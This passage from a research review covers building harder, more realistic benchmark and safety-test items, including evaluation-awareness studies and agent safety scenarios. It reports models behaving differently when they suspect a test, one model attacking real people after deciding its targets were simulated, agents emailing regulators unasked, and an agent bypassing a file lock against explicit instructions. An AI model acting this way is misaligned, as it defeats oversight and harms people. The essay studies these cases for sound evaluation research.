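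Liu and colleagues describe the new answers as valid by construction, but this holds only if every option except the recorded answer is false. Exam questions often ask for the best option, and others may be partly right. In one of the paper's printed examples, a scholar argues that smoking and drinking may not affect lifespan, because ethnic groups that neither smoke nor drink die five to ten years younger. The question asks which statement challenges this most effectively. The recorded answer is statement II, that these groups also eat a monotonous and very high-calorie diet. Statement III is that smoking and drinking are major causes of lung and liver cancer, the two leading causes of death.

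Liu and colleagues agree that III challenges the argument too. Their rule still treats III as false, so "not III and not IV" counts as a right option. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected that option because III challenges the argument, and Liu and colleagues recorded this as a failure to combine its conclusions. The model's reading seems at least as good as theirs. The rule is safe for calculations, where one figure is right and the others are wrong, but someone would have to screen questions that ask for the "best" or "most effective" answer.

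The method also does little to fix leakage. The four statements repeat the original options, so a model that has memorised the correct option can deduce the rest.

### Changing the solution first

*BenchEvolver*, from June 2026, describes a way to produce new programming problems with computed answers. The mutation model rewrites the seed's reference program to solve a harder problem, and is instructed to make one substantial change that the old method can't handle. It then writes a problem statement for the new program and a generator for the test inputs. Running the new program on those inputs produces the expected outputs. The default is 18 generated inputs per problem: five small, five medium, five large and three meant to strain a slow program.

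One seed problem, Copy Arrays, gives a list of whole numbers and a lower and upper limit for each position. The task is to count the lists that stay within the limits and have the same differences between neighbours as the original. Every number must shift by the same amount, so a program can find the range of shifts each position allows and count the shifts that fall in every range.

The harder version replaces differences with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. Suppose the original list is (0, 1), and the limits are 0 to 3 for the first number and 1 to 2 for the second. The valid lists are (0, 1) and (3, 2), so the first number can be 0 or 3 but not 1 or 2, and counting an overlap of ranges no longer works. The tested models solved the seed in all eight attempts and the new version in four of eight, according to the *BenchEvolver*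 project page.

The expected outputs are right for the new program by definition, but the statement may describe a slightly different problem. The pipeline therefore compares three sources of answers to the public examples:

- the reference program;
- a brute-force solver, which is a slow, simple program that a model writes after reading only the statement;
- an output predictor, which is a model that reads only the statement and predicts the outputs.

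For the small XOR example, a brute-force solver would try 0, 1, 2 and 3 as the first number and find that two of them work. If the output predictor also gives two but the reference program gives three, the reference program is probably wrong. If the solver and the predictor give different answers, the problem statement may be unclear. The pipeline repairs whichever part seems wrong and compares the answers again. It discards the problem if three repairs aren't enough. It also runs the brute-force solver on the hidden tests, except where the inputs are too large for it to finish.

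This is a stronger check than asking one model the same question several times, because the solver and the predictor never see the reference program. They can still repeat its mistakes if the same model wrote the program and acts as both solver and predictor. For example, all three might number list positions from zero when the problem statement doesn't mention this convention.

With GPT-5.4-mini as the mutation model, 97.7% of the accepted problems were valid when it started from the solution, compared with 79.3% when it wrote the problem first and then a solution. All candidates went through the three-way comparison, so it seems to have let through many faulty problems in the second group. Starting from the solution apparently prevents faults that the comparison would miss.

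These validity figures come from another model, Claude Opus 4.7, running in the coding tool Claude Code. Its error rate is unknown, so the gap between the two methods is better evidence than either percentage alone. The 97.7% is the best result among the mutation models, and the figure for problems written by Gemini 3 Flash was 89.9%. All the figures are for problems that had already been selected for difficulty, so they reflect any tendency of that selection to favor faulty problems. Even an invalid share of about 10% would be lower than the 19% estimated for a search like HARDEN's, although that estimate depends on an assumption about how many variants start out invalid, and the tasks are very different.

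The new problems were much harder. On the hard split, GPT-5.4 solved 94.8% of the seeds and 49.7% of the problems derived from them. Some of that drop is probably luck, because GPT-5.4 was one of the two models whose failures were used to select the problems. GPT-5.5 was not used in the selection, and its score still fell from 97.1% to 62.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hard split, and 96.7% of the problems it wrote in a smaller trial were valid. If the hard split has a similar share of valid problems, faulty ones would explain only about three points of each drop.

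The check is weaker for scientific programming, where a simple brute-force solver often isn't possible. In one seed from SciCode, a set of such tasks, the program must simulate a pendulum. In the harder version, it must recover an unknown starting state and unknown parameters from a few observations. A model tries to solve each problem from the statement alone, up to three times, and its best attempt has to pass at least half of the tests. A failure can show that the statement omits something important, but a problem can pass this check even if half of its tests are wrong. The developers write that they do not intend the check to certify scientific correctness, and that the solver may share numerical blind spots with the reference.

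### What running a program cannot settle

An answer computed by a program can still be wrong for the question if the question and the program don't match. In SQLMorph, about a quarter of the questions did not fully match their queries, and similar mismatches can occur in programming problems. For example, if a problem asks for a shortest route and there are several, tests made from one reference program may accept only the route that program prints and reject other correct solutions. BenchEvolver's instructions therefore require the problem statement to include the exact rule for breaking ties.

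Tests also cover only some of the possible inputs. In BenchEvolver, the brute-force solver may be too slow for large inputs, so the expected outputs for those inputs depend on the reference program alone. If that program has a fault that appears only at large sizes, the tests will reject correct solutions. A test set that misses an unusual case can accept a solution that fails on it.

No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same on every input. If one could, it could also determine whether any given program ever stops, by comparing it with a program that runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

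Proofs are still possible for particular edits, such as negating a condition and swapping its branches, and for restricted languages. Provers exist for SQL, but they don't settle every case. In *Verifying SQL Queries using Theories of Tables and Relations* (2024), the prover cvc5 ran out of time on some pairs of queries, and another prover, SPES, misclassified a pair that is equivalent only if duplicate rows don't count. *SQL-RewriteBench* (2026) includes 48 cases that test whether a rewritten query keeps its result where such differences tend to arise, including missing values, duplicates and row order. A rewritten query can easily match the original on one database and return a different result on another that contains a single duplicate row.

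The main limit is that programs cannot compute the answers to most realistic tasks, such as deciding whether a long contract lets a company share a document, whether a clinical abstract supports a treatment, or whether an AI agent behaved acceptably. Sometimes a program can do part of the task. The scripts behind MedCalc-Bench, for example, get the arithmetic right but cannot check whether GPT-4 read the patients' notes correctly.

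### Computed answers compared with judged edits

| | Computed answers | Judged edits |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | The answer is right for the formula or program, but the text may not match it | The answer is as reliable as the judge |
| Realism | Limited to changes that a rule or a new program can express | Can imitate the clutter of real documents |
| Reach | Arithmetic, code, databases, and questions with exactly one true option | Any item made of text |

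For mathematics and programming, computing the answer is usually better. It also works better for very difficult items, because nobody has to solve the new problem unaided. The brute-force solver can be slow and simple, so it is often much easier to write than the solution under test.

Judged edits remain the main option for contracts, medical texts and other long documents. They also keep the original question, whereas BenchEvolver replaces it with one that may need different skills. Renaming database columns is one of the few computed edits that keep the question and resemble a problem companies have.

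The two approaches can work together on items like those in FinQA, where the answer is a calculation from a table. A developer could store the gold answer as a small program that finds each figure by its row and column headings, then run it on every variant. This would probably have caught the variant in HARDEN's tests in which figures had moved under the wrong period, because the program would have returned a different number or none. The program would also reject a harmless heading change unless the developer updated it. It would miss a new row called "net revenue, as adjusted", since the original row would still be there, so a judge would still have to read whatever the edit had added.

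## Judging whether the harder item is realistic

An edit must also add only what such a document could contain. Suppose a rewrite replaces every row label in a FinQA table with a code and puts the key in a footnote. The gold answer still follows from the text, and models would probably do worse, but no company publishes its accounts that way. A bank that wanted to know how well a model handles annual reports would learn little from the result. Conversely, a table whose figures have ended up under the wrong period can look genuine even though its gold answer is no longer right. Realism and answer correctness therefore need separate checks.

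Realism is also harder to verify than the answer, because each item has a recorded answer but no recorded degree of realism. Researchers have judged realism using written descriptions of real inputs, people's opinions, and comparisons with real examples. These methods often give different results.

### HARDEN's rubric

HARDEN judges realism with a rubric that Claude Opus 4.8 writes before the search begins. The model receives a description of the task, the data format and the prompts, but none of the items. It then looks online for real examples from at least two other benchmarks and one primary source. For FinQA, it used the benchmarks TAT-QA and FinanceBench, and company filings from EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database. Its instructions forbid it to look at the target benchmark or any copy of it, so that the rubric describes financial reports in general and doesn't reward FinQA's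 quirks.

Kumaran and colleagues' prompts rule out any contact with the target items, but another passage contradicts this by describing how the FinQA rubric was calibrated "against real FinQA benchmark cases". If the rubric was calibrated this way, its high acceptance rate for genuine FinQA items is weaker evidence that it works.

The finished rubric has four dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5.

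| Dimension | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Table | At least eight labelled rows, two columns of values, and numbers in a quarter of the cells |
| Vocabulary | At least six different financial terms |
| Number formatting | At least three accounting conventions, such as negatives in parentheses |
| Question | Names a figure or period in the report and asks for something computable |

A variant passes if it scores at least 4 on every dimension, its table is neither missing nor degenerate, and its numbers follow some accounting convention. The judge reads the variant, the rubric and a profile of the outside sources, but not the seed item.

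Nearly all of these are surface features of the page. The rubric has no criterion for whether subtotals add up or whether the text and the table give the same revenue. The mutation model also receives a summary of the realism criteria, so it can write variants to fit them.

### How the rubric compares with people

To test the check, Kumaran and colleagues collected 60 cases for each of FinQA and PubMedQA. Of each 60, 20 were genuine benchmark items, GPT-5.6 Sol generated 20, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the other 20. Three participants, recruited as in the study of correctness, labelled each case realistic or not, and the majority decided. The table shows the percentage of cases that the check and the participants classified as realistic.

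| Who judged | Genuine items | Invented by GPT-5.6 Sol | Invented by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, on FinQA | 90% | 95% | 0% |
| Participants, on FinQA | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Check, on PubMedQA | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Participants, on PubMedQA | 95% | 100% | 60% |

On FinQA, the check and the participants agreed on 51.7% of the cases. Random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would agree on about 53%, so the check's verdicts had no visible relation to the participants'. The check rejected all 20 GPT-3.5 cases, 19 of them because the table was degenerate, but participants didn't seem to mind a small table.

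The higher agreement on PubMedQA, 85.0%, is what a check that accepted every case would have scored, because the participants accepted 51 of the 60 cases. The check is useful only if it catches the cases that people find unrealistic, and the reported statistics imply that it rejected just one of the nine that the participants rejected. It accepted 90% of GPT-3.5's inventions, and Kumaran and colleagues conclude that its threshold needs recalibrating.

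None of the 120 cases was a HARDEN variant. The study tested whether the check could judge documents that a model had invented from scratch, whereas a variant is mostly genuine text with a few alterations. The study therefore does not show whether the check would detect an odd footnote in an otherwise authentic filing, which is a different kind of fault from a crude table.

### When genuine text looks fake

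The participants' verdicts are not a reliable standard either. They called only 12 of the 20 genuine FinQA items realistic, the same number as for the items GPT-3.5 invented. With so few items, the true acceptance rate for genuine ones could be between about 39% and 78%. The participants may have lacked expertise, but the items also have an unusual format, each combining an excerpt from a report with a question and a series of arithmetic steps. The instructions defined realistic data as having the density and complexity of real records, and a short excerpt can fail that test even when it is authentic.

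People misjudged genuine text more severely in an experiment by Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026). Their benchmark, *EUDAIMONIA*, tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. Of its 969 opening messages, 322 are messages people sent to ChatGPT, and the other 647 are such messages rewritten to make a bad reply more likely. To filter the rewrites, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked each one against three real messages by how likely a person was to have written it. A rewrite passed unless it came last. This filter is lenient, since three quarters of the rewrites would pass if the ranking were random.

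Seven annotators then saw pairs of messages, one real and one rewritten, and tried to pick the real one. They were right only 29% of the time when the rewrite had passed the filter, and 36% when it had failed. Guessing would have made them right about half the time, so they evidently noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because real messages are odder than people expect. Huang and colleagues instead conclude that the annotators could not tell the two apart. A check tuned to the annotators' opinions would favour text that fits people's idea of a real message over text that resembles real messages.

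### Models that notice a test

Realism matters more in safety tests of agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email or a command line. A model that detects signs of a test still has to work out the $18 to answer the duck problem correctly. But if it detects signs that a test is checking whether it will misuse a password, it can leave the password alone, and the test then shows little about how it behaves when it isn't being tested.

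Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which some models voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated in 17% to 21% of cases. A model may voice this suspicion without believing it, and a wary model might also voice it during ordinary work. Even so, good behaviour in the cases where a model voices suspicion is weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

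An unrealistic test can hide misconduct, but it can also give the model a pretext for it if the model suspects a simulation. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

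### The realism win rate

Counting how often a model mentions a test misses any unstated suspicion. For a second measure, the realism win rate, a judge compares pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript. If the judge picks it in five of 20 pairs, the win rate is 25%. A judge that could not tell the two apart would produce a win rate of about 50%.

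Ahlqvist and colleagues use the tested model as the judge, since its perception is what matters. They treat two measures as rough bounds on the model's awareness that it is being tested: its unprompted comments, which probably understate that awareness, and its ability to pick out the test when asked, which probably overstates what it notices on its own.

Their tests run on Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which an "auditor" model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. They tried two ways to make these tests more lifelike. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each move. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy keeps whichever of the two looks more like real use. After two rounds, a knockout tournament selects one of the four. The other method, DISH, keeps the auditor's moves as they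 are and runs the tested model inside the software programmers use it with, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tool descriptions are the real ones.

The table shows win rates in percent. The coding columns come from a separate, smaller set of scenarios.

| Tested model | Standard test | With refinement | Standard coding test | Coding test with DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
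| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

Both methods helped, although for DISH only the gains on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. In the coding tests, using both together gave the best result for every model. All the rates are still far below 50%, and the strongest models remain the hardest to fool.

Some of the gain from refinement may also be an artefact. One copy of the tested model selects the moves that look most real, and another copy judges whether the transcript looks real, so the method optimises for nearly the same thing that the win rate measures. Ahlqvist and colleagues did not validate the win rate against human judgement. But the tested models also voiced less suspicion after refinement, as scored by different judge models, so the improvement is probably not confined to the win rate.

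The dramatic scenarios are only part of what reveals that a test is a test. When the researchers started tests with the opening messages from 50 real coding sessions, so that the tasks were ordinary, neither method alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

### More realism, a different test

Refinement also moved tests away from their original purpose. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges score how closely each test followed its original instructions, from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.5, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 because of the advice it gave as critic. Only about 9% of its critiques took the test's purpose into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. When Opus 4.8 replaced it as critic, the tests continued to follow their instructions. Realism also improved among tests that stayed close to their instructions, so the shift in purpose doesn't account for the gains.

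The more realistic tests also brought out different behaviour. Much of GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the standard tests was drastic, unrequested action, such as emailing a regulator. This tended to happen when the model found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down, and had no human to turn to. The more realistic tests never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns internally instead. Sonnet 4.6, however, behaved worse in the more realistic tests. It refused when the harm was explicit in a standard test, but went along when a plausible colleague buried it in routine work.

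These may be better estimates of how the models behave in practice, but they no longer measure the same thing. A developer who compared GPT-5.5's scores before and after the change might mistake the effect of changing the test for an improvement in the model. If the dangerous combination occurs even rarely, the more realistic tests have also stopped covering it.

### Continuing a real session

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, draw most of the scene from a public record of a programmer working with a coding agent. They cut the record at a natural break and let an auditor model continue for up to three exchanges. A judge scores only what the tested model does after the cut. They produced 900 tests from 100 sessions, three scenarios and three models.

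On a subset of 90 tests, the win rate was 0.42. The real sessions these tests continued scored 0.43 against the same comparison transcripts. This baseline is useful because even real transcripts may not score 0.5. The tests scored 0.012 lower than the real sessions (95% interval: 0.040 lower to 0.015 higher). Tests that the same auditor built from scratch scored 0.29. The tested models' output showed possible suspicion in five of the 900 tests and one of 100 real sessions. In one case, Kimi K3 suggested that a locked file might be a "test/sandbox mechanism".

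The result is encouraging but limited. The 90 tests continue only ten sessions, and the judge compared whole transcripts, of which the invented part may be a small fraction. This doesn't invalidate the measure, since the tested model sees the same mixture, but the auditor had little opportunity to make the transcripts unrealistic. Lim and Neo also suspect that the judge's results for one model were affected by that model being from the same family as the auditor. Their rates can't be compared with those of Ahlqvist and colleagues, who used different judges and different real transcripts.

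HARDEN's variants share this advantage, since they too start from genuine documents. That may do more for their realism than the rubric does.

### When one sentence reverses the label

In a safety test, the label records whether an act was acceptable in the circumstances. Suppose an agent emails a customer list to an outside consultant without asking anyone, and the label is "unacceptable". A rewrite then adds twenty messages to make the agent's inbox more realistic, including one in which the company's privacy officer approves the transfer. The label is now wrong, even though the rewrite kept every original fact and real inboxes contain such approvals.

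Contract items labelled "not mentioned" have the same weakness, because their label also depends on something being absent. When an item judges conduct, many more kinds of added sentence can change the label. For example, a note that the list contains only invented names would make the transfer harmless. Context can also turn an acceptable act into a violation. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.8 skipped approval steps that existed only because some of the realistic instructions had introduced them.

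Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) use this sensitivity in *AURA-Eval*. They took 157 records of agents facing risks that arise in ordinary work, stopped each at a decision point, and asked models for the next thought and action. In one record, the user wants a computer shut down at midnight. The computer is running a video editor in the original and an intensive-care monitor in the variant, so carrying out the identically worded request could kill someone in the variant.

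The paper defines the label with two sets. F contains the actions that would fulfil the request with the tools available, and S contains the actions that would avoid the particular risk. If F ∩ S is empty, no action fulfils the request safely, and the agent should stop, ask or propose something else. If the sets overlap, the agent can fulfil the request safely and doesn't need to refuse. A model then makes a minimal edit that moves an item from one condition to the other, usually by changing the context but sometimes the request.

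The finished set has 1,249 items, including 408 such pairs. Leading models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases without a safe path and 5% to 7% of cases with one. All 20 models did worse when there was no safe path. A rewriting method based on the assumption that small edits don't change the label would have mislabelled one item in every pair.

### A permission that may or may not count

Other edits in AURA-Eval change one source of risk at a time, such as how many people an action affects or whether anyone can review it first. Removing the review had the largest effect. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely on the original, 45 (52.3%) became unsafe. Some of these changes must be chance, because a model that acts safely once may not do so again. But when the edit increased the number of people or files affected, 14 of 78 safe cases (17.9%) became unsafe, so chance can't explain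 most of the difference.

The example Shang and colleagues describe is less clear-cut. Models initially did not send customers' personal data outside the company, but they did once the researchers changed the scenario so that the user had authorised the sharing in advance and was no longer available. Shang and colleagues count this as a failure because the data are the same. But the models may have sent the data because the authorisation removed the reason not to. Whether sending it was acceptable depends on whether the user had the right to authorise it and on what the customers had agreed to. If the scenario doesn't specify this, the change in behaviour could be a sensible response to being given permission. We don't know how many of the 45 cases are like this.

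People disagree about such judgements even when the text is fixed. Shang and colleagues' annotators agreed 88.9% of the time about whether each of 84 sampled actions was safe. A panel of five LLM judges matched the human label on 78.6% of the actions, and on 97.4% of those where the panel was unanimous. The sample deliberately included actions on which the panel had split, so agreement on ordinary cases is probably higher, though it would still be much lower than agreement on the answer to an arithmetic problem.

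When they audited the scenarios, the researchers found two recurring faults. An edit meant to change one source of risk sometimes also changed another, which could make the label wrong. The edits also left the agent's earlier steps untouched, and these sometimes no longer made sense in the new context, which could make the scenario unrealistic. The researchers tightened their rules in response, but the last audit they describe covered only 15 complete scenarios.

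### Checking labels at scale

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) relies even more on models. Human experts wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk. GPT-5.4 expanded these into 100 candidates per kind, and Claude Opus 4.7 helped to score them. The 60 candidates selected for each kind were added to the originals, giving 1,072 scenarios. Experts then inspected a sample.

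Checking a sample can estimate how many scenarios are faulty, but it doesn't remove the faulty ones outside the sample. If experts found no faults in 100 randomly chosen scenarios, up to about 3% of the rest, or about 30 scenarios, could still be faulty at 95% confidence. Sampling also works best for faults that experts can spot on a quick reading, which would not reveal a permission buried in a tool's output.

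Jia and colleagues run every scenario with two descriptions of the agent's authority. In one, they tell the agent that it is "trusted to operate independently" within "normal operational scope", and in the other, they warn it that actions outside normal operations are strictly prohibited. On average across 12 models, 47.1% of the runs were unsafe, and the warning lowered the rate for most kinds of risk.

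Each scenario defines unsafe conduct the same way under both wordings. In one, an agent must not close a building permit while a fire inspection is outstanding. This still holds in the trusting version, because closing the permit early is outside normal scope. The label therefore depends on the short qualification about normal scope. If a rewrite shortened the instruction to "use your own judgement and keep things moving" to make it more natural, closing the permit would be easier to justify, and some reviewers would accept that justification.

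Changing what the agent does while keeping its circumstances the same is no easier to automate. *Judge Reliability Harness* used GPT-4o to alter 16 records of agents' work so that each would break a safety rubric. Reviewers had to correct 14 of them, mainly because GPT-4o's safeguards interfered. When the alterations were meant to satisfy the rubric, only two of 16 needed correction. Four judge models then graded the 16 rubric-breaking records, with the corrections included. Three each caught 14 of the violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11.

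### Adding context while keeping the label

The details that make a workplace scenario convincing, such as who approved what and whether a backup exists, often also decide whether an act is acceptable. Using them freely makes the item more like real work, but somebody will then have to judge the label again. A rewrite that avoids them all will keep its label but add only superficial detail.

A developer can reduce the conflict by listing the features the label depends on and keeping them fixed, much as Weng and colleagues certified rewritten safety policies one dimension at a time. AURA-Eval's sources of risk, plus authority and consent, would be a good starting list. The mutation model could then lengthen the inbox or complicate the task, as long as no new message gave permission or mentioned a safeguard. Reviewers would need to read the whole variant, since an approval could appear anywhere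 in it.

Another option is to state the rule in the item. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, an agent has to edit a file that turns out to be read-only, and the judge looks for any attempt to get round the protection. If the agent has no further instructions, people could disagree about whether unlocking the file is misconduct or part of the job. When Lim and Neo added an explicit prohibition to the project's instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the lock altogether, but Kimi K3 continued, which is hard to defend once the rule is stated. However, the item then tests whether a model obeys a stated limit rather than whether it recognises an unstated one, and real users often state no limit.

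In Lim and Neo's main tests, an LLM judge labels each transcript afresh rather than carrying a fixed label over from one session to the next. The judge reads the real session for what the user wanted, decides whether the later conduct went too far, and marks close decisions as a "tough call". This exposes every label to the errors that LLM judges make, but it lets a developer keep the ambiguous cases and report them separately. Discarding them would leave cleaner labels but remove many of the situations in which a real agent has to use judgement.

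## What a lower score on the harder items shows

The largest of the three Qwen models that Kumaran and colleagues tested scored 73.8% on the original FinQA items and 60.5% on HARDEN's versions. The model may handle untidy financial tables badly, but the score could also have fallen because some gold answers are no longer right, the inputs are longer, the items now test a different skill, or the search picked out weaknesses specific to one model. A developer can test each explanation separately.

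| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model has a real weakness | People solve the variant without seeing the gold answer, and the model still fails it in fresh runs |
| The gold answer is wrong or debatable | People review a random sample of the final variants, including ones the model got right |
| The input is longer | Add neutral text of the same length to the same seeds |
| The variant tests a different skill | Test the added skill alone, for example by asking only which table row holds the figure |
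| The search selected against one model | Score models that had no part in the search |

The fresh runs also remove the luck that comes from keeping the lowest of many noisy scores.

*MMGist* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, uses the term "pseudo-hard" for items that models miss because the items are faulty. These include items with wrong gold answers, ambiguous questions, or grading rules that reject correct responses, for instance because of rounding. A rewrite can introduce rounding faults. If it shows a table's figures to one decimal place instead of two, a correct calculation may differ from the gold answer in the last digit.

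### Filler with and without numbers

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) tested the effect of length on word problems. They built their own version of Apple's unreleased GSM-NoOp from the GSM-Symbolic templates. For each template, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three irrelevant clauses, and a person chose one that didn't affect the calculation but was plausible enough to distract.

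They also wrote two kinds of filler for the same problems. One kind put the distractor's numbers into a purely descriptive remark, and the other replaced the numbers with words such as "some". In the duck problem, the distractor might be that five of the eggs are smaller than average. The two fillers could be that Janet has lived on the farm for five years and that she has lived there for some years. They added phrases such as "as noted" to the shorter text to equalise the lengths.

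The table shows how many points each addition cost when the models reasoned step by step.

| Model | Filler without numbers | Filler with the same numbers | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |

For Llama, the extra text accounts for about 6% of the 17.1-point fall, the extra numbers for another 25%, and the distractor's meaning for the remaining 69%. Meaning accounts for 75% of the fall for Gemma and 87% for Qwen. When Llama had to answer without any working, it lost 10.1 points, 6.3 of them because of the numbers. Extra numbers therefore seem to matter more when a model can't reason first.

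A clause that added an extra step lowered Llama's score by only 3.8 points, so the model handled an extra step better than a clause that required no work. To find out why, Qu and Gomes copied the network's internal state from its run on the filler version of a problem into its run on the distractor version, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer up to layer 22 of 80 but had almost no effect by layer 36. Other experiments suggest that the model selects its operations between those layers. The usual error therefore seems to be a wrong plan, such as subtracting the five small eggs, rather than faulty arithmetic.

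They then doubled the output of 134 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. They had chosen heads that counteract the model's use of the distractor. This corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads.

These results don't separate a real weakness from a wrong gold answer. Neutral filler is unlikely to change the right answer, but a plausible distractor can, as the dispute over Apple's items showed. The 69% is therefore an upper limit on how much of Llama's fall is due to valid distractors. People read only a random subset of the finished items. The 5,000 items come from at most 100 templates with one clause each, so a single ambiguous clause would affect at least 50 items. Of Llama's roughly 1,100 wrong answers, 720 used a number from the distractor, and these came from 37 templates. A second reader could check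 those 37 clauses in an afternoon. All three models also date from 2024, and distractors may affect newer models much less.

Adding one sentence is a weak test of whether length lowers scores, because HARDEN can add whole blocks of text to a contract. A proper control would add as much neutral boilerplate. The longer single rewrites among Kumaran and colleagues' baselines are a rough substitute, and they hardly lowered scores, so length alone probably explains little of HARDEN's effect.

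### Models that had no part in the search

Phang and colleagues found that when a tested model and the filtering model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model's rank never improved after filtering. This is a direct sign that the filtering selected against particular models. A test set built this way can be unfairly hard for models related to the one used to filter it.

Using several models to guide the search may not remove this bias if most of them are related. In the ARENABENCHER experiments, Liu and colleagues used three Llama models, two Qwen models and one Mistral model about equally often, so the Llama family had about half the influence. On the rewritten GSM8K items, the Llama models lost between 31.5 and 47.7 points and the Qwen models lost 31.5 and 35.7, but Mistral lost only 12.8 and rose from fifth place to third. A low starting score doesn't explain Mistral's small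 loss, because the smallest Llama model started lower and lost 31.5 points. The search may have favored rewrites that mainly confuse Llama and Qwen models, though one Mistral model is too little evidence to be sure.

The choice of items can matter a good deal even when nobody rewrites them. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) cites a comparison of models descended from Llama and Qwen. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the items worked very differently for the two families, even among models with equal total scores. On two benchmarks, sorting questions by two of their features turned a near-tie into a lead of six to eleven points for whichever family the sorting favoured. A search against one model could unintentionally select items in a similar way.

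*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* reports a more reassuring result. A model that was not among the seven used to select the questions scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the selected questions, a fall of 13.0 points. The seven models' scores fell by 15.3 points on average. Most of the fall therefore came from dropping easy questions, and only about two points could reflect selection against those seven models. The same comparison would take little work for HARDEN, since it only requires running the finished variants on a few other models.

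### Harder at what?

*Make Benchmarks Live Again* objects that harder items can drift away from the skill they are meant to test. This objection applies even if every gold answer is correct and every model does poorly on the variants.

The ARENABENCHER results give this some support. Using three models instead of one to guide the search made the new GSM8K items harder, but it also lowered the share that an LLM judge rated as testing the original skill, from 94.1% to 91.3%. That share fell by about two points in the common-sense and safety tests as well. In the faulty item that lacked a time limit, the rewrite also added a division to a problem that had needed only multiplication and subtraction.

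Kumaran and colleagues built HARDEN because deployed systems have to handle messy inputs. That is in effect a reply to the objection, but whether it is an adequate one depends on what the score is for. A researcher comparing how well two models calculate should try to exclude differences in table reading. A bank choosing a system to read company filings needs both skills, since a wrong figure does the same harm whether the system misread the table or miscalculated.

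A developer can split the task to learn which skill caused a lower score. In one test, the model gets the crowded table and has to give only the row and column that hold each figure. In another, it gets the figures and has to do the calculation. A model that fails only the first test has trouble reading the table.

The reply justifies adding realistic mess, but HARDEN returns the worst of up to 44 variants of each seed, so 60.5% is closer to a worst case than to the accuracy a bank should expect on ordinary filings. A variant chosen at random from those that passed the checks would give a fairer estimate, and a sample of the bank's own documents would be better still. The search has already scored all the variants that passed, so reporting their average would take almost no extra work. If that average were close to the original score, the difficulty would come from a few rare combinations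 of edits, not from untidy tables in general.

### How much wrong gold answers can hide

Let e be the share of invalid items in a test set, V the model's accuracy on the valid items, and G the rate at which it gives the old answer on the invalid ones. Its observed accuracy is

A = (1 − e)V + eG

and solving for V gives

V = (A − eG) / (1 − e)

G is usually unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1. The model's accuracy on valid items therefore lies between these limits:

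(A − e) / (1 − e) ≤ V ≤ A / (1 − e)

A limit below 0 becomes 0, and a limit above 1 becomes 1. The table applies the formula to the Qwen model's 60.5% on HARDEN's version of FinQA.

| Invalid share of the whole set | Lowest possible V | Highest possible V |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| 5% | 58.4% | 63.7% |
| 10% | 56.1% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 50.6% | 75.6% |

If 20% of the set were invalid, V could be higher than the original 73.8%, so the fall might not reflect any loss of accuracy. But e is a share of all 200 items, and HARDEN made only 61 of them harder for this model. The other 139 are unchanged. If a fifth of the 61 variants were invalid, about 12 items, or 6% of the set, would be affected.

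A fall of 13.3 points on 200 items equals losing full credit on 26.6 items. An invalid variant can account for at most 0.9 of an item, because HARDEN drops variants on which the model never matches the gold answer. Twelve invalid variants would therefore explain at most about 40% of the fall. About half of the 61 variants would have to be invalid to explain all of it, which seems unlikely for FinQA. Luck in the selection could account for some of what invalid variants don't explain.

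Comparisons between models are more sensitive to invalid items. If one model's observed score on a shared set is D higher than another's, its lead on the valid items lies between (D − e)/(1 − e) and (D + e)/(1 − e). Scores alone therefore can't establish a lead when D is smaller than e, the share of invalid items. With 5% of items invalid, an observed lead of 3 points could be anything from a 2-point deficit to an 8-point lead on the valid items.

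### GPT-4's seven wrong answers

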